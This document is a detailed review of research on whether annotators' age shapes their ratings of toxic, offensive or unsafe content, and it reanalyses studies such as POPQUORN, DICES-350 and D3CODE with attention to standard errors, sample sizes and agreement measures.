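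Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether age helps a model predict individual ratings. They trained a model on part of the same data, with a separate output layer for each of 5,002 annotators, then added a layer shared by everyone in an age band. They scored the predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted cases that are correct) and recall (the share of actual cases found), averaged over toxic and non-toxic ratings. For annotators aged 18–24, F1 rose from 59.4 to 60.4 with the age layer, but it reached 60.5 when the researchers shuffled people randomly between the bands. None of the differences was significant. This result is compatible with the age gap in the survey, because the model had already learned from each annotator's own ratings and age could add only what those ratings did not reveal. Still,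 it is a good reason not to assume that a 22-year-old annotator's ratings represent those of people in their twenties.

### Older annotators took more offence at jokes

Pei and Jurgens found higher offensiveness ratings among people over 60, and Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Take it Personally*, found that older annotators were stricter about jokes. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, therefore oversimplify when they summarise earlier research as showing that younger annotators are more likely to label content as hate speech.

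The jokes came from a dataset of 10,000 short texts built for a competition in detecting humour. A fifth of the texts came from a collection of short jokes, and half of those made fun of a common target of hate speech, such as women or a religious minority. The other four-fifths were tweets from humorous and serious accounts. The 1,821 annotators were US citizens and native English speakers with an average age of 40, and about 20 of them rated each text. They first said whether the text was meant to be funny. If they said yes, they rated how funny it was from 1 to 5, or chose "I don't get it". They then said whether it was generally offensive, meaning that it targeted a group or would offend many people, and whether they felt hurt by it, personally or on someone else's behalf.

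People tended to find offensive jokes slightly less funny. Humour had a rank correlation of −0.13 with general offence and −0.19 with personal offence. The link grew stronger with each older age group and was strongest at 56–70, mainly because of older women. A younger annotator might therefore find a joke about a minority both funny and offensive, while an older one who took offence would find it less funny.

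The correlation alone does not show who was more offended. It could be weaker among younger people just because they gave few high offence ratings, which leaves less variation to correlate. However, annotators aged 18–40 did give more low ratings for general offence than expected, and those aged 56–70 were the most likely to give a 5. The pattern was clearer for personal offence.

Meaney and colleagues give no effect sizes for these age differences, but their chi-square statistics allow a rough estimate. If the tests covered all 121,622 ratings of texts judged humorous, Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, is about 0.04 for general offence and 0.06 for personal offence. If the tests covered only a quarter of those ratings, both values would still be below 0.13, so the association is weak. Its statistical significance is probably overstated because the tests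 treat dozens of ratings from one person as if they came from different people.

Some of the difference may also come from how people use rating scales. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that older and younger respondents had different patterns of answers to questions about hate speech, which does not necessarily mean that either group perceived more hate speech. An older annotator who chooses 5 may be no more upset than a younger one who chooses 4.

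The two large studies may point in opposite directions because they used different kinds of text, such as jokes about minorities versus insults in arguments, and asked different questions, "Would this offend many people?" versus "How toxic do you personally find this?" Statistical adjustment may also matter. Meaney and colleagues compared age groups without adjusting for differences in religion and parenthood. If Kumar and colleagues had done the same, the two results might be closer.

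### Removed Reddit comments, with and without context

Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023), in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, examined how seeing what a comment replies to affects annotators' ratings. They collected 1,500 comments that moderators had removed from popular Reddit forums and randomly divided them into three sets of 500, one each for comparing annotators by age, gender and political orientation. Three Mechanical Turk workers from each group rated each comment without context, and another three rated it alongside the title and image of the original post. The age comparison therefore uses 6,000 ratings.

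The table shows the percentage of comments that a majority of each group called toxic, with the ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments in brackets.

| Annotators | Comment alone | With title and image |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 22.2% (1 to 3.5) | 31.0% (1 to 2.2) |
| 30 and over | 29.6% (1 to 2.4) | 34.2% (1 to 1.9) |
| Women | 50.6% (1 to 1.0) | 55.7% (1 to 0.8) |
| Men | 47.4% (1 to 1.1) | 51.4% (1 to 0.9) |
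| Left-leaning | 27.4% (1 to 2.6) | 34.8% (1 to 1.9) |
| Centre | 23.4% (1 to 3.3) | 31.0% (1 to 2.2) |
| Right-leaning | 10.2% (1 to 8.8) | 4.8% (1 to 19.8) |

The older group called more comments toxic, by about seven points when annotators saw the comments alone and three when they also saw the context. Madhyastha and colleagues found neither gap statistically significant, while the differences between political groups were significant and much larger. It is odd that the seven-point gap was not significant, because a gap of 37 comments out of 500 would be significant in a simple paired test of the majority labels, however much the two groups' labels overlapped. But such a test would not account for how few people may have supplied the labels. Each worker could rate up to 50 comments, so as few as 30 people could have supplied all the ratings from one age group in one condition, and a few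 strict workers among them could then produce a gap of seven points.

Comparing the three sets makes this worry more serious. Because the researchers drew them at random from the same 1,500 comments, the sets should be about equally toxic. Yet the men and women called about half of their set toxic, while the two age groups called only about a quarter of theirs toxic. That difference is about three times the age gap, and most of it must come from which workers happened to take part.

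Discarding uncertain ratings could also reverse the apparent age effect. Workers aged 30 and over reported full confidence in 63% of their ratings of comments shown without context, compared with 40% for younger workers. When the researchers counted only confident annotators' votes, the younger group called more comments toxic than the older group did, at 31.2% against 26.8% without context and 43.6% against 27.2% with context.

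The study's design may have kept the difference between age groups small. Workers had to agree with the researchers on at least seven of eight practice examples, which screened out people with very different standards. The "30 and over" group was also probably not very old. In the pilot work, about 40% of workers were in their twenties and 42% in their thirties, so the experiment may mostly compare people in those two decades.

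### Not understanding is different from not being offended

In the joke study, people aged 56–70 were the most likely to answer "I don't get it", and those aged 26–40 were the least likely. However, when Meaney and colleagues compared the age groups joke by joke in the collection of short jokes, the difference was not significant (p = 0.06), and the test statistic they report does not match that p-value.

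Annotators may give a joke a low offence rating because they tolerate it or because they don't understand it. One text in the dataset begins, "In my spare time, I help blind kids", and then explains that "blind" is a verb. Someone who misses the wordplay may see a harmless remark about volunteering and rate it as inoffensive, even if they would object to a joke about blinding children. If the form offers only "toxic" and "not toxic", annotators who miss the joke and those who tolerate it will probably both choose "not toxic". A platform that wants to know what offends older users would then count those who misunderstood the joke as accepting it.

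Sarcasm creates a similar problem. Without context, the majority vote among workers aged 30 and over labelled 15% of the Reddit comments sarcastic, compared with 24% among younger workers. When workers could see the title and image, the figures were 32% and 36%. The gap shrank by about half, which suggests that the older group had been missing some of the sarcasm, though chance may also have contributed because different workers took part in the two conditions.

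Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why people over 35 flagged fewer comments in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. For it to account for the whole gap, people aged 35–44 would have to miss about 13% of the comments they would otherwise flag, even if younger people missed none. If misunderstanding were the cause, people over 65 should flag even fewer comments, since they are likely to be the least familiar with recent slang, but they flagged about as many as people aged 35–44. Misunderstanding could still play a part if the oldest group was stricter about the comments it did understand.

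### Who took part

All three studies provide much less evidence about old people than about middle-aged ones. Only about 520 participants in the survey by Kumar and colleagues were 65 or over, and nobody in the joke study was over 70. Giorgi and colleagues analysed the other large corpus with recorded ages, a set of 135,556 hate speech labels that also comes from Mechanical Turk.

Older workers on a platform such as Mechanical Turk are not a random sample of their generation, because they have chosen to do small online tasks for money. In their survey's description on Mechanical Turk, Kumar and colleagues also warned that the comments might hurt people or bring back bad experiences, and workers could decline the task. Those who most dislike abusive language were probably the most likely to decline. If this was more common among older workers, the survey would make older people look more tolerant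 than they are, and recruiting more participants in the same way would not correct the bias.

Comparing age groups also cannot isolate the effect of age. The Reddit study did not adjust its age comparison for politics, although right-leaning annotators called far fewer comments toxic than others. If the workers over 30 leaned further right, the effect of age alone could be larger than the gap in the table. Researchers can use regression to adjust for traits they recorded, as Kumar and colleagues did for politics and religion, but not for traits they didn't record, such as time spent on 4chan.

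## A dataset built to test annotator background, and what a reanalysis changed

Pei and Jurgens built the POPQUORN dataset to find out whether annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. They recruited people to match the US population by age, sex and race, and found that those over 60 rated comments as more offensive than middle-aged people did. *Who and What?*, by Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, later reanalysed the ratings with a model that accounts for how strict each annotator is. The age differences stayed almost the same size, but none was still statistically significant. The dataset has too few people of each age to settle whether the differences are real.

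### How Pei and Jurgens measured offensiveness

POPQUORN contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people across four tasks, including rating the politeness of emails. For the offensiveness task, 262 Prolific participants gave 13,036 ratings to 1,500 Reddit comments.

The comments came from Ruddit, an earlier dataset of 6,000 Reddit comments with offensiveness scores from −1 to 1. Ruddit's annotators picked the most and least offensive comments from small sets. A strict annotator and a lenient one can make the same choices, so this method would hide an age group that was stricter about everything. Pei and Jurgens instead asked for ratings from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"), which preserve such differences. The average ratings still correlated at 0.67 with the Ruddit scores, so the two methods gave largely similar results about which comments are more offensive.

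Pei and Jurgens left out comments that contained links, had fewer than four words or had more than 100. About half of their sample had Ruddit scores between 0 and 0.5. The reported shares for the four score ranges add up to 110%, so at least one must be a misprint. Participants saw a warning about offensive content, rated 50 comments each in a median of 13 minutes, and then answered questions about their background. Because those questions came last, they could not prompt anyone to rate as a member of their generation.

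The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts each rating from the rater's age, gender, race and education. The model gives every comment its own baseline, so an age group does not look stricter just because it received nastier comments. Compared with people aged 18–24, those aged 60–64 rated comments 0.309 points higher on the five-point scale, and those over 65 rated them 0.117 points higher. All six bands between 25 and 54 rated them lower, by 0.04 to 0.19 points, and five of these differences were significant. The widest gap, between people aged 60–64 and people aged 25–29, is about half a point.

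### The same differences with larger margins of error

Maurer and colleagues fitted this model twice. The first version, like the original, had baselines only for comments. The second added an annotator random intercept, a baseline of strictness for each annotator, which the larger survey's regression also lacked. They compared each age band with people over 65 instead of people aged 18–24, so the figures below differ from the original ones, but the pattern is the same. The standard error, in brackets, is the typical size of the error due to chance.

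| Age band | Difference from over-65s, comment baselines only | Difference from over-65s, comment and annotator baselines | p-value, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | −0.115 (0.042) | −0.122 (0.151) | 0.42 |
| 25–29 | −0.300 (0.045) | −0.297 (0.159) | 0.06 |
| 30–34 | −0.279 (0.042) | −0.277 (0.150) | 0.07 |
| 35–39 | −0.256 (0.042) | −0.262 (0.148) | 0.08 |
| 40–44 | −0.150 (0.043) | −0.148 (0.155) | 0.34 |
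| 45–49 | −0.201 (0.044) | −0.200 (0.158) | 0.21 |
| 50–54 | −0.256 (0.047) | −0.265 (0.167) | 0.11 |
| 55–59 | −0.114 (0.040) | −0.113 (0.142) | 0.43 |
| 60–64 | +0.196 (0.051) | +0.190 (0.180) | 0.29 |

For people aged 60–64, the difference barely changed, from 0.196 to 0.190, but its standard error rose from 0.051 to 0.180, so the difference went from almost four standard errors above zero to about one. No demographic effect stayed significant. Black annotators, for example, still rated comments about 0.19 points higher than Asian annotators did, but the p-value rose from 0.00004 to 0.24.

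The differences hardly change because everyone rated about the same number of comments, so both models average the ratings in much the same way. The models produce different margins of error for those averages.

### Why the standard errors grew

The first model calculates standard errors as if every rating came from a different person, but an average age band has about 1,300 ratings from only about 26 people. Someone who is strict about one comment is usually strict about the next, so a second rating from the same person adds less information than a rating from someone new.

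Suppose each person gives m ratings, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ once the model has allowed for the comments and the person's recorded traits. The variance of a group's average is then larger than the first model assumes by this factor:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Variance is the square of the standard error, so the unrounded standard errors for the 60–64 band give a variance factor of about 12.6. With 50 ratings per person, 1 + 49ρ = 12.6, so ρ is about 0.24.

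A correlation of 0.24 is modest, but it means that 1,300 ratings provide only as much information as about 103 independent ones. Asking each person to rate 100 comments instead of 50 would raise that only to about 106, because the extra ratings would come from the same 26 people. Adding annotators would help much more than collecting more ratings from each one.

Ignoring the correlation makes false alarms common. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. If the standard error is 3.6 times too small, a difference that arises by chance will pass this test about 58% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test, which shuffles ages and counts how often an equally large gap appears, avoids the problem as long as it shuffles ages between people and not between individual ratings.

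Judging roughly from the standard errors, annotators' personal baselines seem to have a standard deviation of about half a point, which is larger than any age difference in the table. The 60–64 band has the largest standard error, so it probably has the fewest people, perhaps 15. The average of 15 people who vary this much would typically differ from the true average for their age group by about 0.14 points.

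### How many annotators would be enough

The age groups may still rate differently, even though the difference is no longer significant. With a standard error of 0.15, POPQUORN had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.42 points, but only about a one in four chance of detecting one of 0.2 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a study needs a standard error 2.8 times smaller than the difference. (That is 1.96 for the usual significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of annotators, so detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about

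262 × (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.2)² ≈ 1,150 annotators.

This is affordable. At the $12 an hour that Pei and Jurgens paid, 13 minutes of rating costs $2.60, so 1,150 people would cost about $3,000 before Prolific's fees. *How to create a representative sample* lists about 1,500 people as the largest US sample Prolific can deliver. Comparing people aged 60–64 with those over 65 would take more annotators, about 1,660, because the standard error for that comparison is 0.18.

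Combining age bands is another way to gain precision. Pei and Jurgens's main conclusion about age was that people over 60 were stricter than middle-aged people. The reanalysis does not test this directly, because it compares single bands with the over-65s. By a rough calculation from the published figures, ratings from people over 60 are about 0.31 points higher than those from people aged 25–54, with a standard error of about 0.10 even after allowing for annotators' baselines. This gap would easily pass an ordinary significance test. However, the ratings jump at 60, and choosing to split the sample there after seeing the jump exaggerates the gap. The gap would not be significant under a stricter test that allows for every possible grouping of the bands. The result is a good reason to run a larger study with the split at 60 chosen in advance.

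Even if a difference of this size were real, we could infer little from it about any one person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) that no single demographic trait explained more than 2.6% of the variation in how people labelled the same POPQUORN comment. Across POPQUORN and two other datasets, pairs of people from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

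The same researchers explain why small group differences can still affect labels. If personal quirks have a variance of σ², they contribute σ²/n to the variance of an average over n people, while a difference the whole group shares stays the same size. In POPQUORN, ratings of the same comment vary with a standard deviation of roughly one point, so an age difference of 0.2 points is hard to see in a single rating. In an average over 100 people, the standard deviation from quirks falls to about 0.1 points, half the size of the age difference. This requires 100 different people, because one person's quirks do not average out over 100 of their own ratings.

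### Age and hateful words, age and politics

The appendix of *Who and What?* contains the direct comparison with Pei and Jurgens. The main analysis tests whether annotators' traits matter more for some comments than for others. It uses four datasets: POPQUORN, D3CODE, the toxicity ratings of Kumar and colleagues, and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, whose 135,556 labels Giorgi and colleagues analysed. Maurer and colleagues measured up to 327 linguistic features of each comment, such as how many of its words appear in lists of abusive terms, and removed features that largely duplicated one another. The remaining features, annotators' traits and the interactions between them gave 455 possible effects to estimate in POPQUORN and 1,652 in the data of Kumar and colleagues.

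Testing so many effects in the usual way would produce dozens of false positives, so Maurer and colleagues used a Bayesian model with a "horseshoe prior", a starting assumption that most effects are close to zero. This prior pulls weak or uncertain estimates strongly towards zero but changes large, certain ones little. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability under the model, excluded zero.

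In POPQUORN, the effects that remained were five linguistic features and two interactions, with no annotator trait by itself. One interaction involved age. Older annotators tended to rate a comment higher the more hateful words it contained, while such words made little difference to the ratings of the youngest. This fits the idea from broadcasting surveys that age matters most when a comment offends through its vocabulary. The count combines several word lists that cover ethnic slurs, sexual terms, insults about intelligence and much else, so the result does not show whether older people react to swearing or to slurs. Maurer and colleagues also ask how different age groups perceive hateful comments that contain no hateful words. A pool of older annotators might miss more of these, but the analysis does not test that.

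This interaction may have the same statistical problem as the original age differences. People probably differ in how strongly they react to hateful words, as well as in overall strictness. The model includes a separate baseline for each annotator but not a random slope, which would let the effect of hateful words vary from person to person. A few older annotators who react strongly to such words could therefore make it look as if their whole age group does. Maurer and colleagues say that random slopes could be informative but were infeasible in models this large; the POPQUORN model alone took more than four days to run. A smaller model with only this interaction would be much easier to fit.

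In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, age interacted with political ideology. Older liberals gave higher hate speech ratings than younger liberals, but older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives. The gap between age groups was widest at the political extremes. Missing random slopes are not a problem here, because age and ideology are both traits of the annotator, and each person's baseline already allows for individual differences. However, the result comes from a small part of the corpus, because Maurer and colleagues kept only comments with at least three annotators who had each rated at least ten comments. This left 17,693 ratings by 1,385 people.

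With a reversal like this, the apparent age difference can depend on a sample's political makeup. Suppose older liberals rate comments 0.3 points higher than younger liberals, and older conservatives rate them 0.3 points lower than younger conservatives. A sample split evenly between liberals and conservatives at every age would show no age difference. A sample with 70% liberals at every age would show older people rating comments 0.12 points higher, even if both samples matched the population's age distribution.

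The other two datasets add less evidence about age. Maurer and colleagues randomly split D3CODE's annotators in half and fitted the same model to each group. The only annotator trait that survived on its own in both groups was the importance people placed on protecting others from harm. Age appeared in an interaction for annotators from Egypt. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both groups, even though the comments and instructions were identical, so an interaction that survives in one dataset may well not appear in another.

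The researchers analysed three random subsets of Kumar and colleagues' data, together about 16% of the total. Two annotator characteristics remained in the results for all three: whether the person was happy to see the comment and whether they thought a website should remove it. Kumar and colleagues had asked these questions about each comment directly after the toxicity question, so the answers are almost second measurements of the same judgement. If younger people find a comment more toxic, they will also be more inclined to remove it, so age will explain little more in a model that already includes the removal answer. The fact that age did not remain in all three subsets is therefore poor evidence against the age difference that Kumar and colleagues found.

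Maurer and colleagues describe their approach as conservative and say it is more likely to miss real effects when samples are smaller. Strong shrinkage is sensible for picking out a few promising effects from hundreds, but it makes the absence of an age effect hard to interpret, because the prior pulls a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points almost to zero when the standard error is large. The researchers also warn that the findings may not apply beyond English and that they could not account for the order in which annotators saw comments. Treating a five-point rating as continuous seems to matter less. On POPQUORN, estimates from models that treated the ratings as ordered categories correlated above 0.91 with the main estimates.

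### Why POPQUORN and the largest survey disagree

Kumar and colleagues found that people under 35 were slightly more likely to flag comments than people aged 35–44, who flagged about as many as older people did. The POPQUORN results partly match this, since people aged 18–24 gave higher ratings than those aged 25–54. But people aged 25–34 were among the strictest in Kumar and colleagues' larger survey and the most lenient in POPQUORN, and people over 60 were stricter only in POPQUORN.

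Chance could account for most of this conflict. The table regroups the POPQUORN results into the age bands that Kumar and colleagues used and compares each band with people aged 35–44, allowing for annotators' baselines. The figures are approximate because they combine published estimates instead of refitting the model.

| Age band in POPQUORN | Difference from ages 35–44, in points | Approximate 95% range |
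|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | +0.09 | −0.16 to 0.33 |
| 25–34 | −0.08 | −0.28 to 0.13 |
| 45–54 | −0.02 | −0.24 to 0.20 |
| 55–64 | +0.18 | −0.02 to 0.39 |
| 65+ | +0.21 | −0.05 to 0.47 |

Every range includes zero, so POPQUORN is compatible with the larger survey's finding of no difference after 35. Kumar and colleagues found a gap between people aged 25–34 and 35–44 that would be about 0.12 points on POPQUORN's scale, just inside the range for that band.

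The larger survey's own result is much less likely to be due to chance. Maurer and colleagues correctly list it among earlier regressions without annotator intercepts, but their criticism of POPQUORN applies to it less directly. Kumar and colleagues modelled the number of comments each participant flagged out of the n they rated, rather than each rating separately. If a participant's chance of flagging a comment is π, this count would have a variance of nπ(1 − π) if ratings were independent. The researchers multiplied this variance by an overdispersion term, φ, estimated from the data. When some people are strict and others lenient, the counts vary more than they would if ratings were independent, so φ rises above 1 and the standard errors grow by a factor of √φ. In this survey, the standard errors are roughly two to three times as large as they would be for independent ratings. The method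 does not link repeat entries by one person, but this is unlikely to matter because the difference between people under 35 and those aged 35–44 is so many standard errors from zero.

If the two studies conflict, the most likely reason is that they adjusted for different factors. Pei and Jurgens controlled for gender, race and education, while Kumar and colleagues also controlled for parenthood, religion and experience of harassment. Parents and religious people rate more strictly, and both groups are more common among older Americans, so some of the age difference in POPQUORN is probably due to religion and parenthood. Adjusting for these could shrink the gap between people over 60 and middle-aged people.

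The comments also came from different sites, with POPQUORN using only Reddit and the larger survey drawing mostly on Twitter. Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people may be stricter because they are less used to the style of Reddit comments, while Kumar and colleagues suggest that younger people may be stricter because they know the slang and recognise the attacks. Either could be true, but since familiarity with such sites can explain both results, it does not help much in choosing between them.

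The difference in wording seems a weaker explanation. POPQUORN asked people to imagine reading the comment on Reddit, then asked "how offensive do you think it is?", while the larger survey asked how toxic they personally found it. In the pilot by Kumar and colleagues, people mentioned profanity about as often when asked what makes a comment offensive (21%) as when asked what makes one toxic (19%), so the word "offensive" seems unlikely to have brought out older people's dislike of swearing much more than "toxic" did. People mentioned insults and threats more often for "toxic", but this could raise younger people's ratings only if younger people were especially sensitive to them.

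A general habit of choosing high numbers doesn't explain the POPQUORN results well either. That habit would make people over 60 rate emails as more polite, and they did, by at least 0.2 points compared with the youngest group. But people aged 25–29 rated emails 0.29 points more polite while rating comments as less offensive. The politeness model also lacked annotator baselines, so these differences are less certain than they look.

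Recruitment could matter more. Older workers on Mechanical Turk may be unusually tolerant of online abuse, but a Prolific sample matched to the population does not necessarily include typical older people either. Prolific currently matches participants in five age bands, the oldest being 55 and over, so it does not control how many are 60–64 or over 65. It revised its bands in 2024, after Pei and Jurgens had collected their data.

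Political views may also have affected POPQUORN's age result, and Pei and Jurgens did not include them in their regression. In a 2024 comparison, *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* found that a Prolific sample close to the census in age and sex was more liberal than a nationally representative one. If POPQUORN's older annotators were mostly liberal and the reversal in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus holds more widely, POPQUORN would show older people as stricter even if older Americans overall were not.

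## Rater pools recruited to balance age groups

Pei and Jurgens matched their annotators to the US population, which still left them with perhaps 15 people aged 60–64. Other researchers set quotas for each age group, so older people make up a larger share of the pool than on an ordinary crowdsourcing platform. The four datasets built this way cover chatbot conversations, online comments, tweets and computer-generated images. Most published results show small age differences or none. The exception is an analysis of the chatbot conversations, in which younger raters called noticeably more of them unsafe, though problems with its age data make the size of that effect uncertain.

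### What age balance can and cannot do

The main benefit is precision, because the uncertainty in a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group. If people's average ratings vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between groups of n₁ and n₂ people has a standard error of

σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With 90 younger and 10 older raters, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' mean ratings is 0.33σ, where σ is the standard deviation of ratings within each group. With 50 raters in each group, it is 0.20σ. A 90:10 split would therefore require about 278 raters to match the precision of 100 raters split evenly. Over-55s made up about 10% of the Mechanical Turk pool used by Kumar and colleagues.

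Balanced recruitment can also separate the effect of age from the effects of other traits, as long as recruiters balance combinations of traits. If every age group has the same mix of genders and ethnicities, neither trait can explain a difference in ratings between the groups. Religion, parenthood and politics could still explain it, and none of the four datasets was balanced for them.

A pool split evenly among age groups does not represent the public. Suppose a third of the votes on a tweet come from people aged 18–22, who make up roughly 8% of US adults. If 70% of them and 42% of everyone older would call the tweet sexist, 51% of the pool's votes would label it sexist, a narrow majority. Weighting the groups by their share of adults lowers the figure to 44%. Researchers who want the public's view can reweight disaggregated data this way, but a majority label from an evenly split pool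 keeps the extra weight given to young people.

Quotas also don't solve the problem that older people who sign up to rate abusive material may be unusually tolerant of it.

### Four designs

DICES-350 comes closest to a controlled experiment, because every rater rated every conversation. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unacceptable. They aimed for ten US raters in each of 12 combinations of three generations and four ethnic groups. They recruited 123 people and removed 19 for poor-quality work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters were far from balanced by age, with 49 from Gen Z, 28 millennials and 27 from Gen X or older.

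Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, which took a median of two minutes per conversation, or about 12 hours for the whole set. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political opinions and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. "Unsafe" is therefore a much broader label than "offensive", and an age difference in it could reflect attitudes to medical misinformation rather than to slurs.

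D3CODE is much larger but more loosely balanced. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each of its 4,554 English comments. Davani and colleagues allowed people aged 18–30 to make up as much as 60% of each region's raters, and they set no age quota for individual comments. A comment with 24 raters would have four over 50 on average, and some would have fewer. Half of the comments had divided earlier annotators, and another 40% mentioned a gender, religion or sexual orientation.

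EXIST, a dataset of English and Spanish tweets for a competition in detecting sexism, balances its annotators by age and gender on each tweet. Six annotators rated every tweet, spread across two genders and three age bands (18–22, 23–45 and 46 or over), which allows for one man and one woman from each band. Because of this balance, a difference in labels between age bands cannot be the result of one band receiving more sexist tweets.

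The newest of the four is DIVE, which contains images instead of text. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited raters in the US and UK through Prolific to fill 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each rater saw about 50 images with the prompts that produced them, such as "a group of typical scientists", and rated how harmful each was to them and how harmful others would find it. Raters needed some education beyond secondary school and had to have agreed in advance to studies with harmful content, so the pool excludes people of any age who avoid such material.

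| Dataset | Items | Raters | Age groups | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 104 | Gen Z: 49; millennial: 28; Gen X or older: 27 | 104 |
| D3CODE | 4,554 comments | 4,309 | 18–30: 2,019; 30–50: 1,495; 50+: 795 | At least 24 |
| EXIST, training set | 6,920 tweets | 725 | 18–22; 23–45; 46+ | 6 |
| DIVE | 1,000 images with prompts | 637 | 18–27; 28–43; 44+, in similar numbers | About 32 |

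In all four datasets, the oldest group starts between the early forties and 50 and has no upper limit. A 50-year-old and an 80-year-old are in the same group, so these datasets provide little information about old people in particular.

### Measuring agreement within and between groups

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a method for finding groups whose members judge alike, and applied it to DICES-350 and D3CODE. It starts with agreement inside a group, for which they mainly used Krippendorff's alpha:

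agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

They then applied the same idea to pairs made up of one person from the group and one from outside it. Dividing the two results gives the Group Association Index:

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else.

A GAI of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement. A GAI above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. A GAI below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders, which can happen when a group contains factions that disagree.

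In the invented example below, two younger and two older raters judge eight comments, and 1 means "offensive".

| Rater | Age group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Younger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Younger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | Older | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Don | Older | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

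Each rater marks half of the comments as offensive, so any two raters would disagree half the time by chance. Amy and Ben disagree on two comments out of eight, which gives an agreement of 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. (This calculation leaves out a small adjustment that Krippendorff's alpha makes for sample size.) Amy disagrees with each older rater on four comments, and Ben disagrees with each on two. The average is three out of eight, so agreement across the groups is 1 − 0.375/0.5 = 0.25. The younger group's GAI is 0.5/0.25 = 2, and the older group's is also 2.

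Neither group is stricter, since each of the four people marked four comments. GAI measures how cohesive a group is, and members of a group with a high GAI can be stricter than other people, more lenient, or equally strict about different things.

Prabhakaran and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether a GAI could be due to chance. They shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, left each person's ratings intact, recalculated the GAI and repeated this many times. There are only six ways to choose which two of Amy, Ben, Carol and Don count as younger. Two of these give the chosen pair a GAI of 2, two give 1.33 and two give 0. A third of the shuffles match the observed value, so it is no evidence of an age pattern. Because each person's ratings stay together, the test avoids the mistake that made POPQUORN's age differences look more certain than they were.

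However, the test's p-value counts only the shuffles that are more extreme than the observed result in the same direction, whichever direction that is. So if age made no difference, a result would fall below p = 0.05 about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Prabhakaran and colleagues also report which results remain significant after a correction for running many tests, and these are more reliable.

### Age groups in DICES-350 and D3CODE

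The table shows the main results for age. "Yes" marks a GAI that remained significant after the correction. D3CODE uses "Sinosphere" to mean China and culturally related countries.

| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | GAI | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, Gen Z | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.966 | No |
| DICES-350, millennials | 0.189 | 0.179 | 1.052 | No |
| DICES-350, Gen X or older | 0.166 | 0.171 | 0.975 | No |
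| D3CODE, 18–30 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 1.068 | Yes |
| D3CODE, 30–50 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.850 | Yes |
| D3CODE, 50+ | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.999 | No |
| D3CODE, Sinosphere, 18–30 | 0.112 | 0.108 | 1.029 | No |
| D3CODE, Sinosphere, 30–50 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.405 | Yes |
| D3CODE, Sinosphere, 50+ | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.225 | Yes |

In DICES-350, raters agreed with other generations about as much as with their own. Some groups defined by both ethnicity and gender agreed more among themselves than with other raters, such as white men, who had a Group Association Index (GAI) of 1.262. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that recruiting a range of ages may matter less for this task than recruiting a range of ethnicities and genders.

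In D3CODE, raters aged 18–30 were slightly more cohesive than chance, and those aged 30–50 were less cohesive. Part of this difference probably comes from where the raters lived. Raters from sub-Saharan Africa, who agreed with one another relatively well (0.142), made up 16% of the youngest band and 11% of the middle one. Raters from the Sinosphere, whose agreement was only 0.087, made up 10% of the youngest band and 15% of the middle one. Stricter age quotas within each region would have removed this difference in regional makeup.

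The pattern also varies by region, so a single worldwide figure for young people averages over regional differences. Among people aged 18–30, the GAI was 1.402 for Western Europeans and 0.634 for those in the Indian cultural sphere, although the second result was not significant after the correction.

The most striking value in the table, a GAI of 2.225 for people over 50 in the Sinosphere, is large mainly because their agreement with everyone else was so low. Their agreement with one another, 0.137, was not significantly higher than random shuffling produced. If their agreement with everyone else had been 0.105, which is typical of D3CODE, their GAI would have been about 1.3.

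The figure of 0.137 also comes from few people. Raters worked through batches of 35 comments, and researchers can compare two people only if they had the same batch. The 104 people over 50 from the Sinosphere were spread across about 130 batches, so only some 30 or 40 pairs would have shared one. Even so, Prabhakaran and colleagues use the result to argue for recruiting particular combinations of region and age. They rank traits by the highest GAI that any group reaches, which favours small groups because their values vary most by chance.

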